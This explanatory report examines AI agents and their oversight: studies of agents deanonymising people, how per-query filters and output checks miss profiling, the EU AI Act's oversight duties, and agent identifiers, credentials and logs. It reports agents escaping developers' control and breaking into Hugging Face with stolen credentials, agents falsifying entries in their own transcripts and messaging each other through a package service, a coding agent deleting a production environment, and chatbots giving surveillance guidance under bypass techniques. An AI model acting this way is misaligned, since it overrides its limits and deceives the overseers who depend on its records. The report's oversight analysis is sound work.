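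Models can also identify people from memorised training data. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves in a question-and-answer forum on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. With web search, the five best model set-ups identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Without search, three models that anyone can download identified 15 to 28 per cent. These rates are far higher than Chen and colleagues found without search, perhaps because the models were newer and people who invite questions from strangers are more likely to appear in training data.

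Search helped partly by confirming guesses. Kimi K3, one of the downloadable models, often searched for the right name before that name had appeared in any results. Without search, it still identified 81 per cent of the people whose names it had guessed this way, but only 25 per cent of those whose names it had first found by searching. A static model therefore poses a moderate risk to people who are already well documented, and an agent extends that risk to people absent from the model's training data.

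### Advice on building a surveillance system

A model without tools can also help by explaining how to build such a system. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) put 110 surveillance requests to the public ChatGPT website between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 requests written in plain language and 40 of the 55 that used known techniques for getting around safety training.

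Fifteen of the requests concerned autonomous surveillance. One asked for a workflow that would monitor journalists and activists and write a daily briefing with recommended follow-up actions. Hussain reports that ChatGPT gave substantive written guidance for eight of the 15, or 53.3 per cent. These eight were two of the seven plain requests and six of the eight that used bypass techniques. The figure does not measure how often an agent carried out surveillance, because Hussain did not test an agent.

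One more helpful answer would have raised the figure to 60 per cent. Hussain also developed the requests by trial and error to see what harmful answers looked like, and only one person judged the answers. The study is good evidence that a free chatbot will sometimes explain how to automate surveillance, but not of how often it will.

### Practical obscurity

In 1978 a CBS journalist and a press-freedom group asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with a corrupt congressman's help. Records of arrests and convictions are usually public somewhere, but the FBI had gathered them into a single file, or rap sheet, for each of more than 24 million people. The Supreme Court held in *United States Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989) that the FBI could withhold the file. Justice John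 Paul Stevens wrote that scattered records have a "practical obscurity". He saw a vast difference between papers a diligent person might find in courthouses around the country and a computerised summary held in one place.

This is the closest the Court has come to describing what a profiling agent does, but the decision offers little protection against one. It interpreted the Freedom of Information Act, and Stevens noted that constitutional privacy was a separate question. It also protected privacy by letting the government withhold a file that already existed. Withholding the FBI's file doesn't stop an agent that can do the diligent search itself. Lermen and colleagues conclude that "practical obscurity", a phrase Stevens also used, no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms.

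The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it, regardless of how hard it is to find. Chen and colleagues list the five things that define a flow: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. The running club publishes the traveller's village and finishing time so that runners can compare results. When the burglar's agent takes the village from the same page, the recipient and the terms have changed, so the flow is wrong even though the page is public.

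The theory explains why people can feel violated when someone collects public facts about them. It is less helpful when people disagree about what is appropriate, as they did when Chen and colleagues asked 60 people whether investigating someone's public information invades that person's privacy. The answers ranged from not at all to severely.

### Private agents and government ones

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private people or companies acting on their own. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called the federal drug agency. The Supreme Court held that the employees' inspection was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because they had not acted for the government. A federal agent could then look, without a warrant, at what they had already seen. Lawyers call this the private-search doctrine.

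If a company's shopping agent came across evidence of fraud in a customer's inbox and the company reported it, *Jacobsen* would probably apply. It would not apply if the police had asked the company to have the agent search the inbox. Courts consider how far the government encouraged or took part in a private search. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railway companies, including tests that federal rules allowed but did not require.

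The law is less clear on what the police may open without a warrant after software has flagged it. Two federal appeals courts have considered cases in which Google's software matched customers' files to known images of child abuse and no employee looked at the files before the police did. The Sixth Circuit allowed the police to open them without a warrant in *United States v. Miller* (2020), but the Ninth Circuit required one in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). The police would have a harder case if they relied on an agent's summary of an inbox, because the agent might have misunderstood an email, whereas Google's software recognised copies of particular images.

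Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the best-documented government customer for this kind of agent. It pays private firms for skip tracing, or finding out where someone lives. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* reports that ICE paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to AI Solutions 87. The company claims its agents quickly find people and map their families and other associates.

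According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement*, ICE has not disclosed the software's technical details or data sources. The contract and the company's marketing suggest, according to the article, that ICE bought a tool to speed up investigators' work, not a system that operates without human oversight. The tool produces leads and does not decide whom to arrest, so "agent" may be partly a sales term here.

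Contractors in the wider programme receive as many as 50,000 names each per month, according to an American Immigration Council analysis reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists an August 2026 report that ICE had placed $57.1 million in new orders with 14 firms, with bonuses based on how many people they locate. The firms search public records and commercial databases, then visit addresses to verify and photograph them. At $3 a profile, an agent like the one Chen and colleagues built could cover 50,000 people for $150,000. The visits should catch some wrong addresses, but only after a contractor has gone to an unrelated person's home.

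A firm that traces people on ICE's orders is not a private party under *Jacobsen*. That may matter little, because courts do not ordinarily treat reading public web pages as a search, whoever does it. The Supreme Court also held in 1984 that judges in deportation hearings can generally use evidence from an unlawful search. The law therefore leaves much of the work of limiting such profiles to the companies that supply the models.

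### Why harmless queries pass a filter

The simplest control is to check each request and refuse the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by instructing four models to refuse privacy-related tasks and running them through four stages of the profiling process. The models refused nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage; the exception was GPT-4o, which refused about 7 per cent of requests at the stage where it drew conclusions. Most of the requests were routine, such as scoring a search result for relevance or extracting the useful parts of a page.

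Even a perfect filter would have the same difficulty if it checked each query separately. The burglar's agent asks for a conference programme, race results, a building permit and a husband's posts, and the filter would pass all four because each query is harmless on its own. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking their own method for the same reason, since its steps of summarising, searching and ranking are also harmless individually.

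Checking an agent's final answer is not enough, because the agent may have retrieved a person's name without reporting it. Wen and Li told 12 model set-ups not to identify anyone in a test using 143 of their interviews. Average accuracy in naming the right person fell from 75 to 22 per cent, but in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already retrieved it in its searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro never named the right person, yet it had retrieved the name for 62 per cent of the interviews.

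The output check can miss answers that identify a person without naming them. Of the answers without a name, 58 per cent described the person in detail, including occupation and employer. One gave a researcher's field, two institutions and an unusual job title, which would be enough for anyone to find the name with an ordinary search. Names the user never sees are weaker evidence against the check because they may do little harm, although they may still be in the agent's log.

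Someone reading the whole trajectory could see that the agent was building a profile of one person, but not why the user wanted it. A burglar's agent and a reporter's agent might visit the same pages in the same order.

### Journalists and fraud investigators

Controls on compiling information would therefore also obstruct people with good reasons to do it. The ruling in *Reporters Committee* kept a file from a journalist investigating political corruption. Banks compare records from different sources to detect fraud, and Hussain points out that journalists use some of the same profiling techniques as stalkers.

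Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, measured how much a privacy rule reduces a model's usefulness. They gave models pairs of small tables, one of them anonymous, that had exactly one person in common. Some requests called only for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In these cases, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person 77 per cent of the time without being asked, and GPT-5 did so 13 per cent of the time. Instructions to protect privacy cut Claude's rate to 7 per cent, while the share of tasks it completed fell only from 97 to 92 per cent. That loss is worth accepting because the user did not need to know who the person was.

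The trade-off was much worse when the user needed to find a specific person, such as a customer suspected of posting anonymous reviews to boost a product's ratings. With the privacy instructions, Claude completed 45 per cent of these tasks, down from 99. GPT-5's completion rate fell only from 87 to 82 per cent, but it found the target in just 2 per cent of cases, so it usually finished the task without giving the user the answer.

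A law against compiling public facts would also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. Three months after *Reporters Committee*, the Supreme Court held in *Florida Star v. B. J. F.* that Florida could not penalise a newspaper for printing a rape victim's name taken from a police report. The government may keep its own records closed, but it has much less power to restrict what people do with facts they have lawfully obtained.

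Restricting access by purpose is more promising. California once released the addresses of people who had been arrested only to those who declared an approved purpose, such as journalism, scholarship or private investigation. In 1999 the Supreme Court rejected a broad challenge to that law from a company that sold the addresses. An AI provider could similarly allow occasional searches without question but ask customers who look up thousands of people to identify themselves and explain why. Some would lie, and reporters might resent describing an investigation to a technology company. But even when the provider cannot tell why a customer is searching, it can see from its records how many people the customer is looking up.

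A provider's rules do not bind someone who runs a downloaded model, and Kimi K3, one such model, was among the five best set-ups that Wen and Li tested. The remaining safeguard against such users is to limit what gets published. Removing names is often not enough. When Wen and Li used standard software to mask names and places in the 143 interviews, at least one model still identified the person in 85 per cent of them. The running club could make the traveller harder to find by listing its members by initials and leaving out their villages, but the building permit would still carry her name and address.

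## The EU AI Act applied to agents

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design certain AI systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. It became law in 2024, when few companies sold agents, and it does not define "agent". Its rules still apply to agents, but they divide responsibility in a way that works best when each company knows what it is selling and how its customers will use it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for the models inside agents. It is now questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

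### A model, a system and a customer

The Act has separate rules for an agent and for the model inside it. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider must document it, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models count as posing systemic risk, either because their training took more than 10²⁵ calculations or because the European Commission has designated them. Their providers must also test them, keep them secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether the model is designated.

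The finished agent is an AI system. The company that sells it under its own name is the provider, and an organisation that uses it at work is a deployer. Both have extensive duties if the system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety-critical part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it has a use listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing.

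| Company | Main duties | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model and, if it poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk | Which tools and accounts other people will connect |
| System provider | If the agent is high-risk, manage its risks and make oversight possible | What each customer will use it for |
| Deployer | If the agent is high-risk, follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it | How the model behaved in testing |

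Suppose a software company uses someone else's model to build an agent that answers email and arranges meetings. A retailer buys the agent, connects it to a database of job applicants and tells it to rank the applicants. The agent is now doing work the Act classes as high-risk, although neither the model nor the software has changed.

Article 25 deals with this by moving the provider's duties to a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer would then count as the provider and be responsible for the technical documentation and risk management of software it did not write. Nannini and colleagues advise companies like the software company to exclude high-risk uses, both in the contract and technically, or to design for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply. Otherwise, a customer's high-risk use could still leave the company with a provider's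 obligations, or at least a duty to help the customer meet them.

A company can forbid customers by contract from using its office agent for recruitment, but preventing that use is harder. Even if the company leaves out a direct connection to recruitment software, an agent with a browser can open the same software as a website. Designing every office agent to the standard of a recruitment system would be expensive, so many companies will probably rely on the contract. That would leave the heaviest duties with customers, who know least about how the agent works.

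Connecting a model to new systems doesn't trigger the AI Act's rules for models. Nannini and colleagues describe Commission guidelines under which a company that modifies another company's model becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Giving the model access to a bank account requires no training, so it doesn't count toward that threshold, however much risk it adds.

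Enforcement of the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices is also divided. According to a Commission announcement carried by 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities cover most others. A national authority would therefore enforce those rules for the retailer's agent, while the AI Office in Brussels would oversee its model.

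### Duties that start in 2027

The Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, do not apply yet. For listed uses such as recruitment, they were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Some other rules already cover agents. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Act also bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and the European Commission considers these bans particularly relevant to agents. The Commission thinks the existing definitions cover agents, but it calls its views on the subject "only preliminary".

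Many agents will never count as high-risk under the Act. Nannini and colleagues class personal assistants that manage email and book travel as systems subject to transparency and data protection duties. The Lisbon traveller could lose the price of her ticket without the oversight rules applying to her agent.

Coding agents also usually fall outside the high-risk category, though they can do far more damage. *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. The list of high-risk uses is based mostly on the kinds of decision that affect people's rights and safety, so it is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do.

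### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for signs of problems, and interpret its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must be free to ignore the system or to override or reverse its output, and they need a stop button or a similar way to halt it in a safe state. Article 26 adds that the deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

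The Act does not generally require a person to approve every action. It comes close for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the Act leaves providers and deployers to work out how closely someone has to watch.

### Three hundred actions an hour

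Suppose the retailer's agent takes 300 actions an hour as it opens applications, scores them, books interviews and sends rejections. One employee oversees it, so she has 12 seconds for each action. If a proper check takes a minute, she can check a fifth of the actions.

The agent takes 2,400 actions over an eight-hour day. If 0.5 per cent are wrong, it makes 12 mistakes. If its overseer spent two hours checking 120 randomly chosen actions, she would have about a 46 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake, assuming she recognises it. Checking all day would raise the chance to about 93 per cent, but she would still miss nine or ten of the 12 on average. Finding one mistake may be enough if they all have the same cause, but it is much less useful if they don't.

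Her power to override the agent depends on when she uses it. She can correct a ranking before anyone acts on it, but she cannot unsend a rejection, and an applicant who receives an apology a week later may have taken another job. The stop button helps only once she notices a problem. If that takes ten minutes, the agent will have taken another 50 actions. A safe state is also harder to define for an agent than for a machine with moving parts. Stopping this agent could leave a day's interviews cancelled and no new ones booked.

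The provider could solve much of this by making the agent hold its rejections until the end of the day and group them by reason. The employee could then review them while she could still reverse them, and see patterns that no single decision would reveal. Rejecting one applicant because of a gap in employment might look reasonable, but forty such rejections could show that the agent was turning away people who had taken parental leave. Holding the rejections delays them by a few hours, which hardly matters in recruitment but would matter a great deal for an agent that responds to network failures.

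Nannini and colleagues propose a more general way to decide which actions need human approval. A company would organize an agent's work into four levels: the field, the business process, the type of decision and the particular action. A letter rejecting a job applicant, for example, would inherit the risk rating of hiring decisions in general. The software would then use details of the case, such as the model's confidence, to determine whether to ask a person, so the same type of decision could go through automatically in one case and need approval in another.

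This would direct the employee's limited time to the actions that matter most. But it relies on the company classifying each action correctly in advance. OpenAI's agents left each other messages on a service meant for installing software, and such a scheme could easily have rated that as routine.

### What the fly laboratory noticed

Article 14 assumes that a competent person who can see what the system is doing can recognise when it goes wrong. Passi and Singh studied how hard this is in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks.

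In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group. Its answer fell within the accepted margin, so it would have passed an output check. The scientists discovered only by reviewing the agent's work that it had used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but a different one could have produced a badly wrong answer.

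Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick test for this. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as the fly walks. If they didn't, he knew something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

Ryo also described an error that such a plot might not reveal. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph still looks plausible.

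The scientists could therefore notice a wrong method if they reconstructed the agent's steps, and a gross error if they knew which graph to draw. They could not rely on checking whether the result looked plausible to catch the shortcut or the one-frame shift. These few cases come from one laboratory, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The team examined most of the work afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously, so the fieldwork is better evidence about auditing than about live supervision.

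Conditions in the laboratory were unusually favourable, though, because the scientists had designed the tasks, knew how to do them properly and did not have to keep up with the agents. The retailer's employee does have to keep up, and she has no correct ranking of applicants to check the agent's against.

Giving her more information would not necessarily help. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation can be incomplete or wrong. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few cues chosen for the task, like Ryo's graph, while they can still intervene. Whoever chooses the cues has to know the work well, and each cue covers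 only the errors that person thought of.

Passi and Singh's objection to pause buttons does not apply to Article 14 itself, which requires understanding and monitoring as well as a stop button. But providers may treat the button as the main requirement, because they can demonstrate it in seconds, whereas showing that an overseer understands an agent would take something like the laboratory's tests. The overseer may then become what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure she had no real chance to prevent.

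### The Commission starts asking questions

Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, long before the high-risk duties take effect. The Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

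The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duty to assess and reduce that risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests also covered cybersecurity and copyright.

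The European Commission's independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page. On the same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that one topic was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

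The Commission later asked for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to a November report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

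The AI Office may struggle to check what companies tell it. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that it had 140 staff before its new powers took effect, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents needed an AI model to get through the transcripts of one incident. Uuk describes an open letter, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, that urges the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties rest largely on what providers report about themselves. If the Office only requested information, it would still depend on those reports.

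### Whether the Act reaches a test

Both incidents happened during testing, which the Act largely exempts. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

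Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped during development (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The wording of the Act supports him. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not fit an accidental escape well.

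An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

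The comparison explains why the public has an interest in what happens inside a test, but it also shows a weakness in the official's position. A laboratory has to contain a virus before it escapes. If the Act applies only after an escape, the company had no duty under it when precautions would have helped. Kagan rejected similar after-the-fact reasoning in *Chatrie*. A company also needs to know whether the law covers a test before the test begins.

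The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that this duty covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. On this view, the Commission would be examining how a company managed the risks of a model it sells, and the escape would be evidence that it had managed them badly. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

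That argument is much stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than for the unreleased research model that most of the agents ran on. It is harder to say that the company had placed that model on any market.

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests another way the Act could apply to unreleased models. It covers providers that put a system into service for their own use in the Union, so a company that uses an unreleased model for everyday work, such as writing its software, could fall within the Act even if no customer ever sees the model. Testing before that point would remain exempt, as would a model that the company developed and used solely for scientific research. The words "in the Union" make the argument harder to apply to American companies, since much of their internal use may take place elsewhere. Pistillo also considers the rule that covers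 foreign providers when people use a system's output in the EU. That rule is an awkward fit for an agent that breaks into someone's server, because people don't "use" the commands it runs there in the ordinary sense.

Without an exemption, developers may run fewer tests with safeguards off, or disclose less about them, because each test could lead to a fine. But a test connected to the internet can harm people who never agreed to take part. Requiring secure containment would protect those people without restricting which abilities a developer may test.

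Timing could cause a further dispute. The duties for models already applied in July, but the power to fine companies for breaking them did not take effect until August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate after that power took effect.

### General rules and a finished product

Supporters of the Act's approach can point out that it was written to outlast particular designs. Its definition of an AI system covers machines with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which describes an agent well. Nannini and colleagues regard the lack of a separate category for agents as deliberate, because a definition based on how software works would need constant revision. Article 14 similarly requires more oversight as autonomy and risk increase, so it can apply to an agent that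 takes 300 actions an hour without setting a number that would soon be out of date.

But general wording has not always been enough. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations as chatbots spread. General wording also leaves companies unsure what to do. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards under development would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

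The case against the Act is more about its procedure than its definitions. The high-risk rules are modelled on European product safety law. A provider states what a product is for, assesses its risks, shows that it meets the requirements and then sells it. If someone later changes the product substantially in a way the original assessment did not foresee, it needs a new assessment. This works for a lift or an X-ray machine, which does much the same thing a year after it is sold as on the first day.

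An agent can change without anyone updating it, for example by storing memories, adopting new ways of working or gaining access to another account. Nannini and colleagues say that with agents it is particularly difficult to distinguish adaptation the provider anticipated from a substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

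That conclusion counts partly in the Act's favour, because it means the law bars companies from selling such agents for high-risk uses. The ban is sensible for recruitment or medicine, but it will work only if authorities can tell which agents have drifted, and the Act relies mainly on providers to find out.

The definitions therefore seem adaptable enough, but an assessment before sale can cover only part of what an agent will later do. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start by making a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For an agent like the Dot that Voorhees described, that inventory would be out of date as soon as the user approved a new connection. The provider would need records of what the agent did after the sale to keep it current.

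## Identifiers and activity logs for agents

A personal agent's actions are recorded in many companies' logs, but usually nothing shows which entries are its own. Police in Norfolk avoided this problem with cars because every car carries a licence plate. The main proposal for tracking agents is to give them a similar identifier, which would also make their users easier to track.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

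In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues examined three measures: identifiers attached to an agent's actions, monitoring while it works, and logs for later investigation. They presented these as options that needed more research rather than rules to adopt at once.

The simplest identifier shows a website only that an agent is present. It could be a short label on each request, much like the user-agent string that Amazon wanted from Perplexity. A more specific identifier would single out a particular agent and point to an "agent card", which could list the underlying model's test results, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it. If several people reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could look up its card and ask the company operating the agent to investigate or shut it down.

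A company can monitor activity without storing anything. A filter in a messaging app can delete a harmful message without keeping the conversation, and software watching an agent could pause a suspicious payment until the user confirms it. But such software can stop only the problems it detects at the time. It would probably miss the wrong ticket to Lisbon, because nothing about the purchase looked odd.

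The traveller needs a log to explain that mistake. The company running the agent can record nearly everything the agent reads and does. Chan and colleagues point out that logs may have to outlast the agent, because harm can appear late or the user may start a second agent that continues the first one's work. In July, one of OpenAI's agents left its work to another agent in a similar way.

### Buying a ticket with credentials

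An identifier shows which agent is asking, but an airline also needs to know whether the customer agreed to the purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove this using two standards that websites already use, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a user allow one service to read data held by another, such as a calendar app that reads an airline itinerary. OpenID Connect adds a way to check who the user is.

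The scheme uses three tokens, which are digitally signed records.

| Token | Where it comes from | What it tells a website |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | An identity provider issues and signs it | Who the user is |
| Agent-ID token | The user or developer registers the agent with the identity provider | Which agent this is, and possibly its abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | The user issues and signs it | What this agent may do for this user, and until when |

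Suppose the Lisbon traveller buys her ticket this way. She signs in to an identity provider, a company such as Google that confirms her identity to other sites. The developer registered her agent with the same provider when she set it up. She then signs a delegation token that lets the agent spend up to €400 on one return flight to Lisbon within the next 24 hours. The token includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each of the other two, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent.

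The agent needs no credentials to compare fares, but it presents the tokens at the airline's checkout. The airline checks that the signatures are valid, the fingerprints match, and the permission has not expired. Then it compares the purchase with her limits. The airline would refuse a fare of €460, even if the agent had concluded that she would be happy to pay it. If the fare is €380, the airline charges the card she has stored with it and saves the agent's identifier with the booking.

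This is safer than giving the agent her card number and telling it to stay within budget, because a malicious web page might cause the agent to ignore her instructions. Under the scheme, the airline enforces the limit with ordinary software, and the agent never handles the card number.

If the traveller changes her mind before the purchase, she can revoke the delegation token. The token can include an address where the airline can check whether it is still valid, but revoking it stops the purchase only if the airline checks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only once, at the start, and recommends checking every request. Otherwise, an agent that logged in at nine could still buy a ticket at ten, even if its user had withdrawn permission at half past nine.

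The scheme might not have prevented the original mistake. If the traveller had put the correct dates in the token, the airline could have refused a flight on any other date. But South and colleagues suggest that people describe the limits in ordinary language, have a model translate them into precise rules, and then approve those rules. If the model took the dates from last year's invitation and the traveller approved them without noticing, the agent would buy the wrong ticket with valid credentials. They acknowledge that people may miss translation errors, and that frequent approval requests can lead people to agree without reading.

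The tokens also prove only that the customer authorised the agent, so Amazon could use them to confirm a customer's authorisation and still refuse Comet access.

### Guidance from three governments

Governments have started to recommend parts of this, but they have not settled on a common identifier. NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on agents on 17 February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes research on agent identity and voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry will write. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's cybersecurity centre also released a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. These are early steps, and the initiative does not specify which identifier a shop should expect from an agent.

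The Australian guidance is more specific. It advises organisations to give each agent its own cryptographic keys, list it in a registry, and refuse access to any unlisted agent. NSA (2026) announced on 30 April that it had joined the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand in issuing the guidance.

It also warns against sharing keys between agents. If OpenAI's test agents had not shared a login for the package service, METR's researchers might simply have looked up which agent wrote each message. Identifiers can probably help soonest in settings like this one, because one organisation controls both the agents and the service. A company's internal registry does not help an outside service, such as an airline, recognise that company's agent.

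Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January by the government body IMDA, recommends tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It also recommends that organisations record whether an agent is acting for someone or independently, and that users not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Singapore has since expanded its guidance on risks from groups of agents, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit*.

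IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems are generally designed for one user with fixed permissions, so they work poorly when an agent serves several people with different rights or creates other agents to help it. If the Lisbon agent starts a second agent to compare hotels, the hotel needs to know whose authority the second agent has. Cancelling the first agent's permission should also stop the second, but Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had a method for determining when one agent had created another.

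Some of the necessary technology is already in use. The Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, has added support for OAuth. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests in 2025 so that sites could confirm they came from OpenAI. Another program can copy a user-agent string but cannot forge this signature without OpenAI's secret key. But the signature does not show which customer sent the agent or what that customer allowed it to do.

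### Agents that stay anonymous

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave out the identifier. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but an agent that operates an ordinary browser can imitate a person, so a missing identifier does not prove that the visitor is human.

Chan and colleagues expected companies that run agents as a service to account for much of agents' activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through those companies. That reason is weaker now that downloadable models such as Kimi K3 can compete with commercial ones. Most users may still choose commercial services for convenience, but people who want to hide their activity can run a capable model themselves.

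A website could instead require every visitor to prove that they are human. Chan and colleagues suggest this for high-risk actions, for which some industries already verify customers' identities. The requirement would make sense for an order of dangerous chemicals, but extending it to everything, including purchases of running shoes, would burden many people who have never used an agent.

Refusing unidentified agents could also give large developers too much power. If shops accepted agents only from a few approved companies, customers would have to use those companies' agents and accept any intrusive logging that came with them. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates, as a model for certifying independent agents. Such a certificate would show that an identifier is genuine, but not that the agent behaves well.

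Even a compulsory identifier would do little against an intruder that has someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The Australian guidance warns that an attacker who steals a trusted agent's keys can look like that agent until the attacker does something abnormal. Identifiers therefore help most with agents like the Lisbon traveller's, which make mistakes but have no reason to hide.

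### Joining and reading the logs

If the airline and the hotel both saved the same agent identifier, an investigator could match their entries and put them in order. But someone would still have to persuade both companies to share their logs. An identifier in every entry might not have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face compare records any faster if neither company was looking for it.

One advantage of separate logs is that an agent cannot easily alter all of them. Some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in their own transcripts. The Australian guidance recommends preventing agents from writing to the logs, requiring a person to approve any request to delete them, and comparing agents' reports with independent records. If the Lisbon agent recorded the wrong flight date in its own log, comparing it with the airline's booking would reveal the error.

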